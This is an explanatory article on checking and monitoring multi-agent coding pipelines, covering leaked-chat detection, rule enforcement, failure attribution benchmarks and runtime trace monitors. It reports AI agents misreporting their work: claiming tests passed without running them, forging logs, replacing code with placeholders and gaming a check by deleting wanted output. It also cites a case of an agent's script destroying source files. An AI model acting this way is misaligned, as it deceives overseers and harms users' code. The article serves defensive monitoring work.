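The third line has the form of a type annotation, a note about the kind of value a variable holds, and recent versions of Python don't evaluate annotations when a program starts. The last two lines are a comment and a string, and chatter in either, or in a documentation file, passes every syntax check. The guide *How Agent Harnesses Edit Files* describes a coding agent, OpenCode, that checks for syntax errors after every edit and reports them to the model, so this check is practical to run constantly.

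In compiled languages such as C and Go, building the program also reveals undefined names and mismatched types, but in Python a build catches little that parsing doesn't. A build result applies only to the files as they were when the build ran. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user describes an agent that reported a successful build and then ran a script that damaged about 54 C files, many of which were left with only a single line break. The harness therefore has to repeat its checks on the final files.

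For Python, a separate tool can look up every import and name in the project's other files and the installed packages. Without running the program, it would find "Done" and probably the undefined class that crashed ChatDev's gomoku game. But it confirms only that something with the right name exists. *Gistify! Codebase-Level Understanding via Runtime Execution* (2025), which tests models on condensing the relevant parts of a project into a single file, describes an attempt to satisfy the imports with a mock version of the package instead of the code itself.

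None of these checks looks specifically for agent chatter. A simple check could search for typical phrases, such as "Sure, here is". *Comment Checker*, an add-on for coding agents, similarly uses patterns in the parsed code to detect empty comments like "Helper function to calculate sum". Phrase lists can flag legitimate text and miss chatter. A game may legitimately print "Great! You win", while "The board should redraw properly now" could be an ordinary comment or a message to the reviewer. Mentions of AI are also a poor clue, because developers name AI tools in their own comments. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) collected 35,361 such comments, naming tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, from Python and JavaScript files. A pipeline could search for narrower clues, such as its own end markers or a sentence addressed to "Programmer".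 A language model could judge the doubtful cases, but it would cost more and make errors of its own.

Running the program takes the most work, because the harness has to install packages and isolate the program from the rest of the machine. A run will expose "Done" at the top level but not in a function that the program never calls. A program can also start successfully without doing its job, so its behaviour has to be tested too.

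An ordinary program, not the agent that wrote the code, should run these checks and read the results. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 547 confirmed safety incidents among 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and tools. In 86 of them, an agent claimed without evidence to have done something, and 53 involved forged evidence, such as a made-up log. These numbers don't show how often agents do this, because people report the incidents that hurt them, but a validator that relies on an agent's own report of a test result is unsafe.

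### AgentFixer

Mulian, Galanti and colleagues at IBM built a broader set of validators, which they describe in *AgentFixer* (March 2026). They started with three kinds of failure: inputs or outputs in the wrong format, information that changes between stages, and actions that don't match an agent's stated reasoning. They took these from earlier studies of agents and from failures of CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system for office and web tasks. Nearly 38% of the task failures they saw in production involved output that the next component couldn't parse.

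They wrote 15 detectors. Four apply fixed rules, and the other 11 ask a language model for a verdict, reasons and three suggested corrections.

| What the detectors examine | Detectors | Method | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to an agent | 3 | Model | Breaches of the required fields, instructions or format |
| The agent's standing prompt | 4 | Model | Contradictions, mismatched examples, too few kinds of example, missing edge cases |
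| The agent's output | 3 | Model | Breaches of the required fields, instructions or format |
| Characters in the output | 2 | Rules | Strange characters, excessive repetition |
| Python code | 1 | Rules | Syntax errors |
| Consistency | 2 | One of each | Altered or invented facts, actions that contradict the reasoning |

The syntax detector uses Python's own parser, but only after another tool has decided that the output contains Python. Mulian and colleagues tuned that tool to avoid mistaking prose for code, even though it then misses some code. In a pipeline like ChatDev, a file containing a lot of chat might therefore never reach the syntax check.

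They ran CUGA on 24 tasks in AppWorld, the environment of simulated apps, with three models. GPT-4o solved 14 tasks, Mistral Medium 10 and Llama 4 Maverick 8, using 1,940 model calls in total. The detectors found problems with input and output formats throughout, and missing instructions for edge cases in every agent's prompt. The agent that plans app use had the most problems overall. Python syntax errors were much less common with GPT-4o than with the other two models.

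Two other tools searched for the cause of a failed run, one using the model calls and the other using the detectors' results. The second traced one failure to an input field called "applications" that should have been "available_apps". The researchers also showed a model a failed run alongside a successful run of the same task. They judged the resulting explanation better than one based on the failed run alone in 12 of 26 pairs, and never worse.

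Mulian and colleagues report detection rates of 64–88% and say that many of the problems, especially minor ones, didn't make a run fail. That sensitivity is useful to engineers looking for weak prompts, but it makes the detectors unsuitable as a gate, because they would hold up most of the work, including work that was going to succeed. They don't report how many of the alarms were correct or how many problems the detectors missed.

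They then rewrote CUGA's prompts. They corrected examples that contradicted the instructions, used the same variable names everywhere, tied the planner's output more closely to the required fields and added examples of how to divide complex tasks. They measured the effect on 204 tasks from WebArena, a test in which agents operate copies of real websites:

| Model | Solved in at least one of three tries | Average success rate |
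|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% → 52% | 41% → 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% → 46% | 32% → 35% |
| Mistral Medium | 35% → 42% | 30% → 34% |

Across the three models, 30 task results improved and 7 got worse, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gains came from better prompts, and nobody tried improving the prompts without the detectors' help, so the experiment shows that the whole process was worthwhile but not that the detectors are accurate. The team also gave every agent a series of fallback parsers, from a strict one to one that guesses at the intended structure. They say this made parsing more reliable but give no figure.

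AgentFixer has no detector for leaked text. Its format detectors might flag a greeting in an agent's output if the agent's prompt says to return only code. Once the greeting is in a file that the next agent receives as input, the detectors would have to detect it in that file.

### Turning written rules into checks

A general validator doesn't check the rules specific to a project. Many projects now keep these rules in a text file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads but may not follow. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns such files into programs that check the agent's work.

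ContextCov first splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend. A model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense alone and assigns it to one of four groups. Rules about commands become small programs that intercept a command before it runs and stop it if it breaks the rule. Rules about code become searches of the parsed code. Rules about which parts of a project may depend on others become tests on a map of the project's imports. The fourth group contains rules that need judgement, such as a ban on using another component's stored settings. For these, a language model reads the change and can only issue a warning.

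ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm", it blocks the three main alternatives to pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, throughout the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm but won't notice a missed violation.

The test of ContextCov used 12 Python projects and 300 real problems from them. The projects had no instruction files from that period, so a model wrote some from existing documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks, which flagged 5,435 possible breaches in the projects' existing code. People examined a sample of 384 and confirmed 82.8%, so about one alarm in six was false. The sample can't show how many breaches the checks missed.

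GPT-5.2 then attempted each problem in three ways: with the instruction file alone, with feedback from a model acting as reviewer, and with feedback from ContextCov. The last two allowed up to five rounds of correction.

| Feedback | Changes with no detected breach | Problems solved | Runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% | – |
| Model reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% | 28% |
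| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 10% |

The first column favours ContextCov because it counts breaches using ContextCov's own checks. The reviewer's 50.3% is also doubtful. The paper gives the same count of clean changes and the same average number of breaches when the reviewer itself judges those changes, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The share of problems solved is better evidence because it comes from independent tests. ContextCov's lead on that measure is small but statistically significant, which suggests that enforcing the rules at least didn't hinder the agent.

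Many written rules are too vague for a program to check. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found 357 rules about dependencies in projects' instruction files, but its method could test only 176 of them against the code. The rule "Source files must contain no messages to other agents" is clear to a person, but a program would need a way to recognise such a message. Sharma didn't test this kind of rule.

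### Why most alarms could be false

No validator appears to have published accuracy figures for leaked text, so the following example uses assumed ones. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 files, 2% of which contain leaked text. A detector finds 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 3% of the clean files. That gives

20 × 0.90 = 18 true alarms,

980 × 0.03 ≈ 29 false alarms.

Only 18 of the 47 alarms (38%) are correct, and the detector misses two leaks. Clean files are so much more common than files with leaks that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. If 20% of the files had leaks, the same detector would raise 180 true alarms and 24 false ones.

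Automatic rejection makes this worse, because a program usually has several files and one alarm is enough to stop it. If the errors are independent, the chance that a clean program with 20 files triggers at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

Nearly half of the good programs would go back to the programmer agent, which might break them while trying to remove chat they don't contain.

A pipeline can safely reject a Python file that doesn't parse, because almost every such alarm is correct. A search for chatter should at first produce only a warning, much as ContextCov does for rules that need judgement. The designer would have to reduce false alarms before rejection was reasonable, for example by acting only when two different detectors agree. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.5% would leave about five false alarms in the example, against the same 18 true ones. The designer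 would need to test the detector on files that people have labelled, including clean files with friendly comments and on-screen messages, before relying on any such figure.

### What to do when a check fails

The simplest response is to reject the file and ask the agent to try again. This works best when the error message names the actual fault, but compiler errors caused by a stray sentence often don't. Even a clear warning helps some models much more than others. When Lee and Kang required models to wrap a whole document in a fenced block, Claude Opus 4.5 got the fence marks wrong 99.6% of the time and GLM-4.7 98.0%. With hints about the marks in the prompt, Opus failed 21.3% of the time and GLM still failed 97.4%. The models got these hints in advance rather than on a retry, but the results suggest that some models would repeat the fault until they reached the retry limit. False alarms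 are riskier, because if the detector flags a chatbot program's greeting, the agent can pass the check by deleting the greeting that the user asked for.

Repair by rule is faster and needs no model. *prompt-fence-strip*, a small software library, removes backticks, openings such as "Sure, here you go:" and closing offers of help. It keeps only the first fenced block, so a message with two files would lose the second. If it finds no block, it trims only the blank space at the ends and leaves any greeting in place. The harness should also tell the agent what it changed. *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization*, from the coding-tool company Sweep, explains that when the saved file differs from the version in Claude's context, Claude's next edit fails and it has to read the file again. The harness should keep a copy of the original too, because a faulty automatic rewrite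 can destroy a file. In the Antigravity report, a script that was doing a different job from removing chatter emptied the C files because it opened each one for writing, which erased the contents, before reading it. The editor's undo function did nothing, and the user had to restore the project from Git, losing any work not yet saved there.

A model asked to rewrite the file can remove a remark that no fixed rule anticipates, but it may also change or omit correct code. In *Composer applies comments like // rest of code*, a Cursor user describes an assistant that replaced working code with a comment saying that it was unchanged. The resulting file can still parse. *koda-core 0.2.3*, a component for coding agents, checks for such placeholders before it accepts an edit, and Roo Code, a coding agent, compares a new file's length with the predicted length to detect incomplete writes. For leaked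 text, the harness can apply a stricter test by comparing the old and new versions and accepting the new one only if the sole change is the removal of the flagged lines.

Pausing for a person to review the file is the safest response when the check is uncertain and the file matters. According to *How Agent Harnesses Edit Files*, Grok CLI shows the user each change before writing it, and the user can approve, modify or skip it. This is slow and defeats the purpose of a pipeline meant to run unattended. With the assumed detector, the person would find nothing wrong in about three of every five flagged files, and might soon start approving them without reading.

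## Can the failures be caught in the agents' conversation?

Some failures can't be detected from the generated files. If a tester agent reports that the tests passed without running any, main.py looks the same as it would after a real test. A monitor, a system outside the pipeline that reads the trace, can compare the report with the record of what ran. It can also flag agents that repeat a finished step, drift from the request, ignore a message or overstep their roles, as ChatDev's chief product officer did by closing discussions too early.

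Cemri and colleagues print a trace from AppWorld's simulated apps. A phone agent had the username format required for login but didn't pass it on to the supervising agent, which didn't request it. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as a result. The conversation contains everything needed to explain this failure, but the end result shows only that the task wasn't done.

The trace can also show where leaked text came from. Suppose main.py opens with "Sure! Here is the finished game." A monitor can look up the programmer agent's original message and check whether the model put that sentence inside the fenced code block. If it was outside the block, the parser wrongly copied it into the file. If the sentence was already in the previous version of the file, the leak happened at an earlier step. A text search can do these checks if the harness keeps every message and every version of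 each file.

### What the log has to record

Not every log is complete enough to catch failures this way. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) review 90 studies and distinguish three places where a harness can record events: the run as a whole, each call to a model or tool, and the messages between agents. A log of only the messages would include an agent's statement that "All tests pass" but wouldn't show whether any test ran. Wang and colleagues also warn that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence.

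*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had this problem with Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends subagents to search for information. Users complained that it missed things that were easy to find, but the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools. They found the failures after they began recording full traces of the system in use.

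### Labelling the failures in a trace

Cemri and colleagues labelled all 1,642 traces automatically with OpenAI's o1 model, which worked from the experts' definitions and examples. For each trace, it marks which of MAST's 14 failure modes are present and gives a reason.

Its recall (the share of real failures it found) was 0.77, and its precision (the share of its labels that were correct) was 0.833. Out of 100 real failures, it would find 77. It would assign about 92 labels (77 / 0.833), of which about 15 would be false. Without the worked examples, it would find only 62 failures and assign about 29 false labels.

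The annotator's 94% accuracy overstates how well it detects failures. For every 100 real failures, it made 38 errors, of which 23 were misses and 15 were false labels. If these are 6% of all judgements, there were about 640 judgements, and the failure mode was absent in about 540 of them. A program that always answered "absent" would therefore score 84%. Cohen's kappa is a better guide, and the annotator's 0.77 is below the 0.88 between the experts.

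The test was also small, because the studies it drew on had only 21 expert-labelled traces. A run with a label can still succeed. Repeated steps, for example, were as common in ChatDev's successful runs as in its failed ones, so a monitor that stopped every run with a label would stop many good ones. The annotator is more useful for comparing systems or finding common problems across many runs.

### Which agent, and at which step?

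Failure attribution means finding which agent caused a failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a definition of it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and created Who&When, the dataset that most later work uses.

They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adapt, would have turned the failed run into a success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τ(t) be the run τ with step t corrected. The step to find is then

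t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0.

The dataset has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, the general-purpose assistant, and have 5 to 130 steps. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files and calculations, not requests for software.

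Three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for each one. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. The three discussed those labels until they agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run. The experts had to imagine the corrected run to judge whether a correction would have saved it, which is hard when a run contains several mistakes.

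Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to search a trace:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trace and names the agent and step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

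These are the percentages of correct answers from GPT-4o when it didn't have the solution to the original task, as would usually be the case for a monitor:

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
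| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole conversation at once was the best way to find the agent responsible for a failure. Without the correct solution, no method found the faulty step on the generated teams as often as random guessing would. With the solution, reading step by step found it 25.5% of the time. Averaged over both kinds of team, with and without the solution, the best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

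The three methods did worse on longer traces and found almost none of the decisive steps in Magentic-One runs with more than about 90 steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, two models designed for extended reasoning, didn't solve the problem either.

The results are more useful when a developer doesn't need an exact answer. Reading everything at once came within five steps of the right step in 43% of the Magentic-One runs. Across all those runs, every method also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A developer can use that to decide which agent to improve, even if many individual diagnoses are wrong.

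### Later methods on the same runs

Newer methods do much better, mainly by requiring the model to justify its answer. In *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a judge model proposes a step and writes arguments that it is a mistake, that it is the earliest decisive one, and that correcting it would have made the run succeed. Separate model calls score each argument. If the combined score is too low, the judge tries again with the criticism as input.

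*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should have gone. The model receives the request, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between, so the agents' faulty reasoning can't influence the description. FALAT then summarises the trace in sections, picks out suspicious steps and works out whether each one introduced an error or passed one on. For each of the three steps most likely to have caused the failure, a model judges whether a correction would have saved the run. FALAT doesn't rerun the agents to check this.

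| Method and model | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 51.6% | – | 27.6% |
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | 68.0% | 46.0% | 66.3% | 25.9% |
| FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.7% | 38.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |

At best, FALAT and RAFFLES find the exact step in about half of the short runs and under a third of the long ones. It is uncertain which method is better, because FALAT's 1.5-point lead amounts to about one of the 58 Magentic-One runs.

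Results for the same model also differ widely between papers. Rafi and colleagues cite earlier figures in which Claude Sonnet 4, reading the whole trace at once, finds the step in 38.8% of the generated runs and 18.9% of the Magentic-One runs. Zhu and colleagues measured 29.4% and 3.5%. The prompts may have differed, or one test may have supplied the correct solution, so some of the apparent progress between papers could come from differences in set-up.

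Rerunning a task seems to help with long traces. Zhu and colleagues list a method called FAMAS that does this. It finds the faulty step in 41.4% of the Magentic-One runs, more than any of the methods above, but in only 23.8% of the generated ones. Rerunning the task also takes a lot of compute.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the kind of error first, then the agent responsible. A model checks the whole trace against one statement at a time, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements", and decides whether the trace supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each supported statement, the model then names the agent. This made models better at recognising kinds of error, but on Who&When it sometimes made them worse at naming the agent. The F1 score for getting both right, which combines precision and recall, never exceeded 7.4% out of a possible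 100%. The method doesn't name a step, so its results can't be compared with those in the table.

A shortlist of suspect steps may be more practical than a single answer, since a developer could check five steps in a few minutes. On TraceElephant, a newer set of failed runs, the method in *ReCast* (2026) ranked the right step first in 35.7% of one group of runs and in the top five in 78.0%.

### Checking claims against the record

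*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method suited to catching false claims of success. The system generates rules from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the trace so far, checks each step against them, and gives a judge model a list of violations with the evidence. In one customer-service run, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a rule that the number had to match the tool's answer, recounted the options and found that it didn't. A similar rule for a coding pipeline could require a recorded test run before any message that reports passing tests.

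On 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When, AgentRx found the right step 36.4% of the time. The same judge without the list found it 32.6% of the time, a difference of fewer than two runs. The gain was larger on 45 runs that included some by software-development agents, from 51.9% to 61.5%. Those runs were also much shorter, with a median of 10 steps, versus 33 for Magentic-One.

The list can also mislead the judge. In one run, the lead agent hallucinated that it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of its work around that file. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. The violation was real, but it resulted from the earlier mistake.

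### When people disagree about the cause

The scores above all depend on human labels, which are open to dispute. Barke and colleagues relabelled their 44 runs to mark the first mistake from which the agents never recovered. In one run, the Who&When label marks a step that went wrong, but the lead agent recovered by giving the job to a different agent. The lead agent later invented a file path, and the agents never recovered from that mistake. A method could reasonably name either step, but it would get credit under only one set of labels.

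Some newer datasets allow for more than one answer about what caused a run to fail. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark in which several steps in a run can contribute to its failure. According to *DeFA* (2026), some runs in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, also have more than one acceptable answer.

Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent to look for an action that made success impossible, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up, for instance by handing the customer to a human, when it could still have finished the job.

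For those runs, the convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67–96% of the time on their data. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best such rule:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule based on position alone.

If always naming the last step would be correct in 75% of runs, a method that names the correct step in 80% gains only 5 points over that baseline. On runs where the agent gave up, the tested methods gained nothing, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

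When a parser causes chat text to leak into source files, the failure fits neither Who&When nor MAST well. An attribution method limited to agents would have to attribute the failure to the programmer agent, even though its message was correctly formatted. A developer might then rewrite a prompt that didn't cause the problem.

### Noticing a failure while the agents work

Attribution starts from a run known to have failed, but a monitor in a working pipeline first has to detect the failure, and a model's verdict can be a poor guide. Naagarajan and Streif had Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model judge 660 customer-service runs, and it labeled 99% of them failures. Since 90% of the runs had failed, its verdicts were usually right but did little to separate good runs from bad.

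They also compared how well different signals ranked the runs, measured by the probability that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Signal | Probability |
|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.433 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| The agent model's internal activity | 0.787 |

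Counting steps worked better than having a model judge the run. The best signal compares the numbers inside the agent's model at each step with those from successful runs. It needs no labelled failures, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide. On a subset of failures with no tool errors, its score fell to 0.624. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should be used to choose which runs a person reviews first, not to replace the review.

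Step counts may be less informative in a role-playing pipeline, where the chain largely fixes the order of the work. They could still reveal a review that runs much longer than usual.

*EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks for failures during a run. Each time an agent finishes its part, the monitor converts the agent's reasoning into a list of numbers and compares it with stored examples from past failures. When all the agents have finished, it does the same for the whole trace. If it finds a close match, it prompts the agent to reconsider its answer or has the team plan again. After a user rejects a result, an expert can add the new failure to the stored examples.

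The researchers trained the comparison model on variations of the same questions, assuming that similar questions lead to similar reasoning. This meant they didn't need labelled failures for this part. They tested EAGER on AutoGen-Code and SWE-Agent, which work on code, and on RCLAgent, which analyses traces and performance data.

| Measure | AutoGen-Code | RCLAgent | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
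| Detecting a failure (F1) | 73.6% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosing it (F1) | 63.2% | 78.8% | 69.5% |
| Average delay | 5.2 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

The delay is short enough for live use. ChatDev averaged 15.7 turns per project in E2EDev, so a five-second check after every turn would add about 80 seconds. The detection scores are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report precision and recall separately. An F1 of 80% could mean the monitor misses few failures but often interrupts good work, or the reverse.

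EAGER depends on failures recurring. That seems realistic for a pipeline that does one kind of job. AutoGen-Code's failures fell into three types, and nearly half were incorrect code. But a new pipeline has no past failures to compare with, and an unfamiliar failure may match nothing in the store. The benefit of intervening also looks modest so far. With EAGER, the share of cases in which RCLAgent ranked the right answer first rose from 28.5% to 30.2%. The researchers describe their evaluation as preliminary.

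### Length, cost and shared blind spots

The traces that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines. At ten tokens a line, that would be 150,000 tokens, more than many models can read at once. Splitting a trace into sections solves this, but a monitor can then miss connections between distant steps. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in FALAT, which processes each section separately.

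Monitoring can use as many tokens as the work it monitors. Reading a whole Magentic-One trace at once used an average of 17,106 tokens, and reading it step by step used 87,720. Combining the two methods found more of the decisive steps (12.3%) but used 149,177 tokens. ChatDev used about 54,000 prompt tokens to write a whole application in E2EDev, which cost 19 cents with GPT-4o. RAFFLES costs about 12 cents for a nine-step trace, and AgentRx costs about 18 cents per trace in its cheaper mode, compared with 5 cents for its judge alone. It makes sense to run cheap checks on every trace and save these methods for runs that a test, a user or a simple rule has flagged.

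More model calls don't guarantee an independent opinion. RAFFLES kept the same wrong answer through every round of criticism in about 21% of the generated runs and 17% of the Magentic-One runs. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to overconfident evaluators. The judge and its critics used the same model, much as ChatDev's programmer and reviewer do, so they may have shared a misunderstanding. A rule that looks for a recorded test run doesn't have this weakness, but it can only check what someone thought to write down.

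### Reading the trace by hand

People also struggle to diagnose failures from raw traces. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) showed failed runs of a coding agent to ten software developers. They identified the cause correctly 42% of the time from the raw trace, 68% with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and 89% with a structured report that included a diagram of the run, an explanation and suggested repairs. The average time to understand a failure fell from 8.4 minutes with the raw trace to 3.0 with the report.

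The study was very small, and each person saw only one failure in each format. It used a single agent on short Python problems, often with a deliberately low limit on attempts. In more than half of the failures, the agent simply reached that limit. A conversation among several agents would probably be harder to summarise. Still, the results suggest that the way a failure is presented matters, and that an automatic diagnosis can help a person who checks it.

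AGDebugger, a tool that Cemri and colleagues mention, lets developers inspect the agents' message history and edit it to correct or steer the team. A developer who suspected that a greeting in the programmer's message had caused a leak could delete the greeting and see whether the leak disappeared from the next version of the file. The result would be stronger evidence of the cause than an opinion about the trace, though a different edit might have worked too, as Ma and colleagues found when they repaired failed runs.

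### Planting known faults

None of these studies measured how well a monitor detects leaked text. One way to measure this is to plant leaks, so that the tester knows the cause of each one and the labels aren't in dispute. Huang, Zhou and colleagues used a similar method when they made one agent in a team unreliable to see how much the team's performance dropped.

A test might start with 100 clean runs. In 20, the experimenter would put a remark inside the programmer's code block, so the right answer would be the programmer. In another 20, the message would be correct but an altered parser would copy a sentence from outside the block, so the right answer would be the parser. In 20 more, the remark would already be in the file that the programmer received, so the right answer would be an earlier step. The other 40 runs would stay clean to measure false alarms.

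Forty clean runs wouldn't be enough to trust the monitor with automatic rejection. If the true false-alarm rate were 7%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 40 runs would still be

0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 5%.

If 300 clean runs produced no false alarms, the same reasoning would put the false-alarm rate below about 1%. The planted remarks would also have to resemble real ones, because a monitor that flags "Sure! Here is the finished game." may still miss a line that reads like an ordinary comment.
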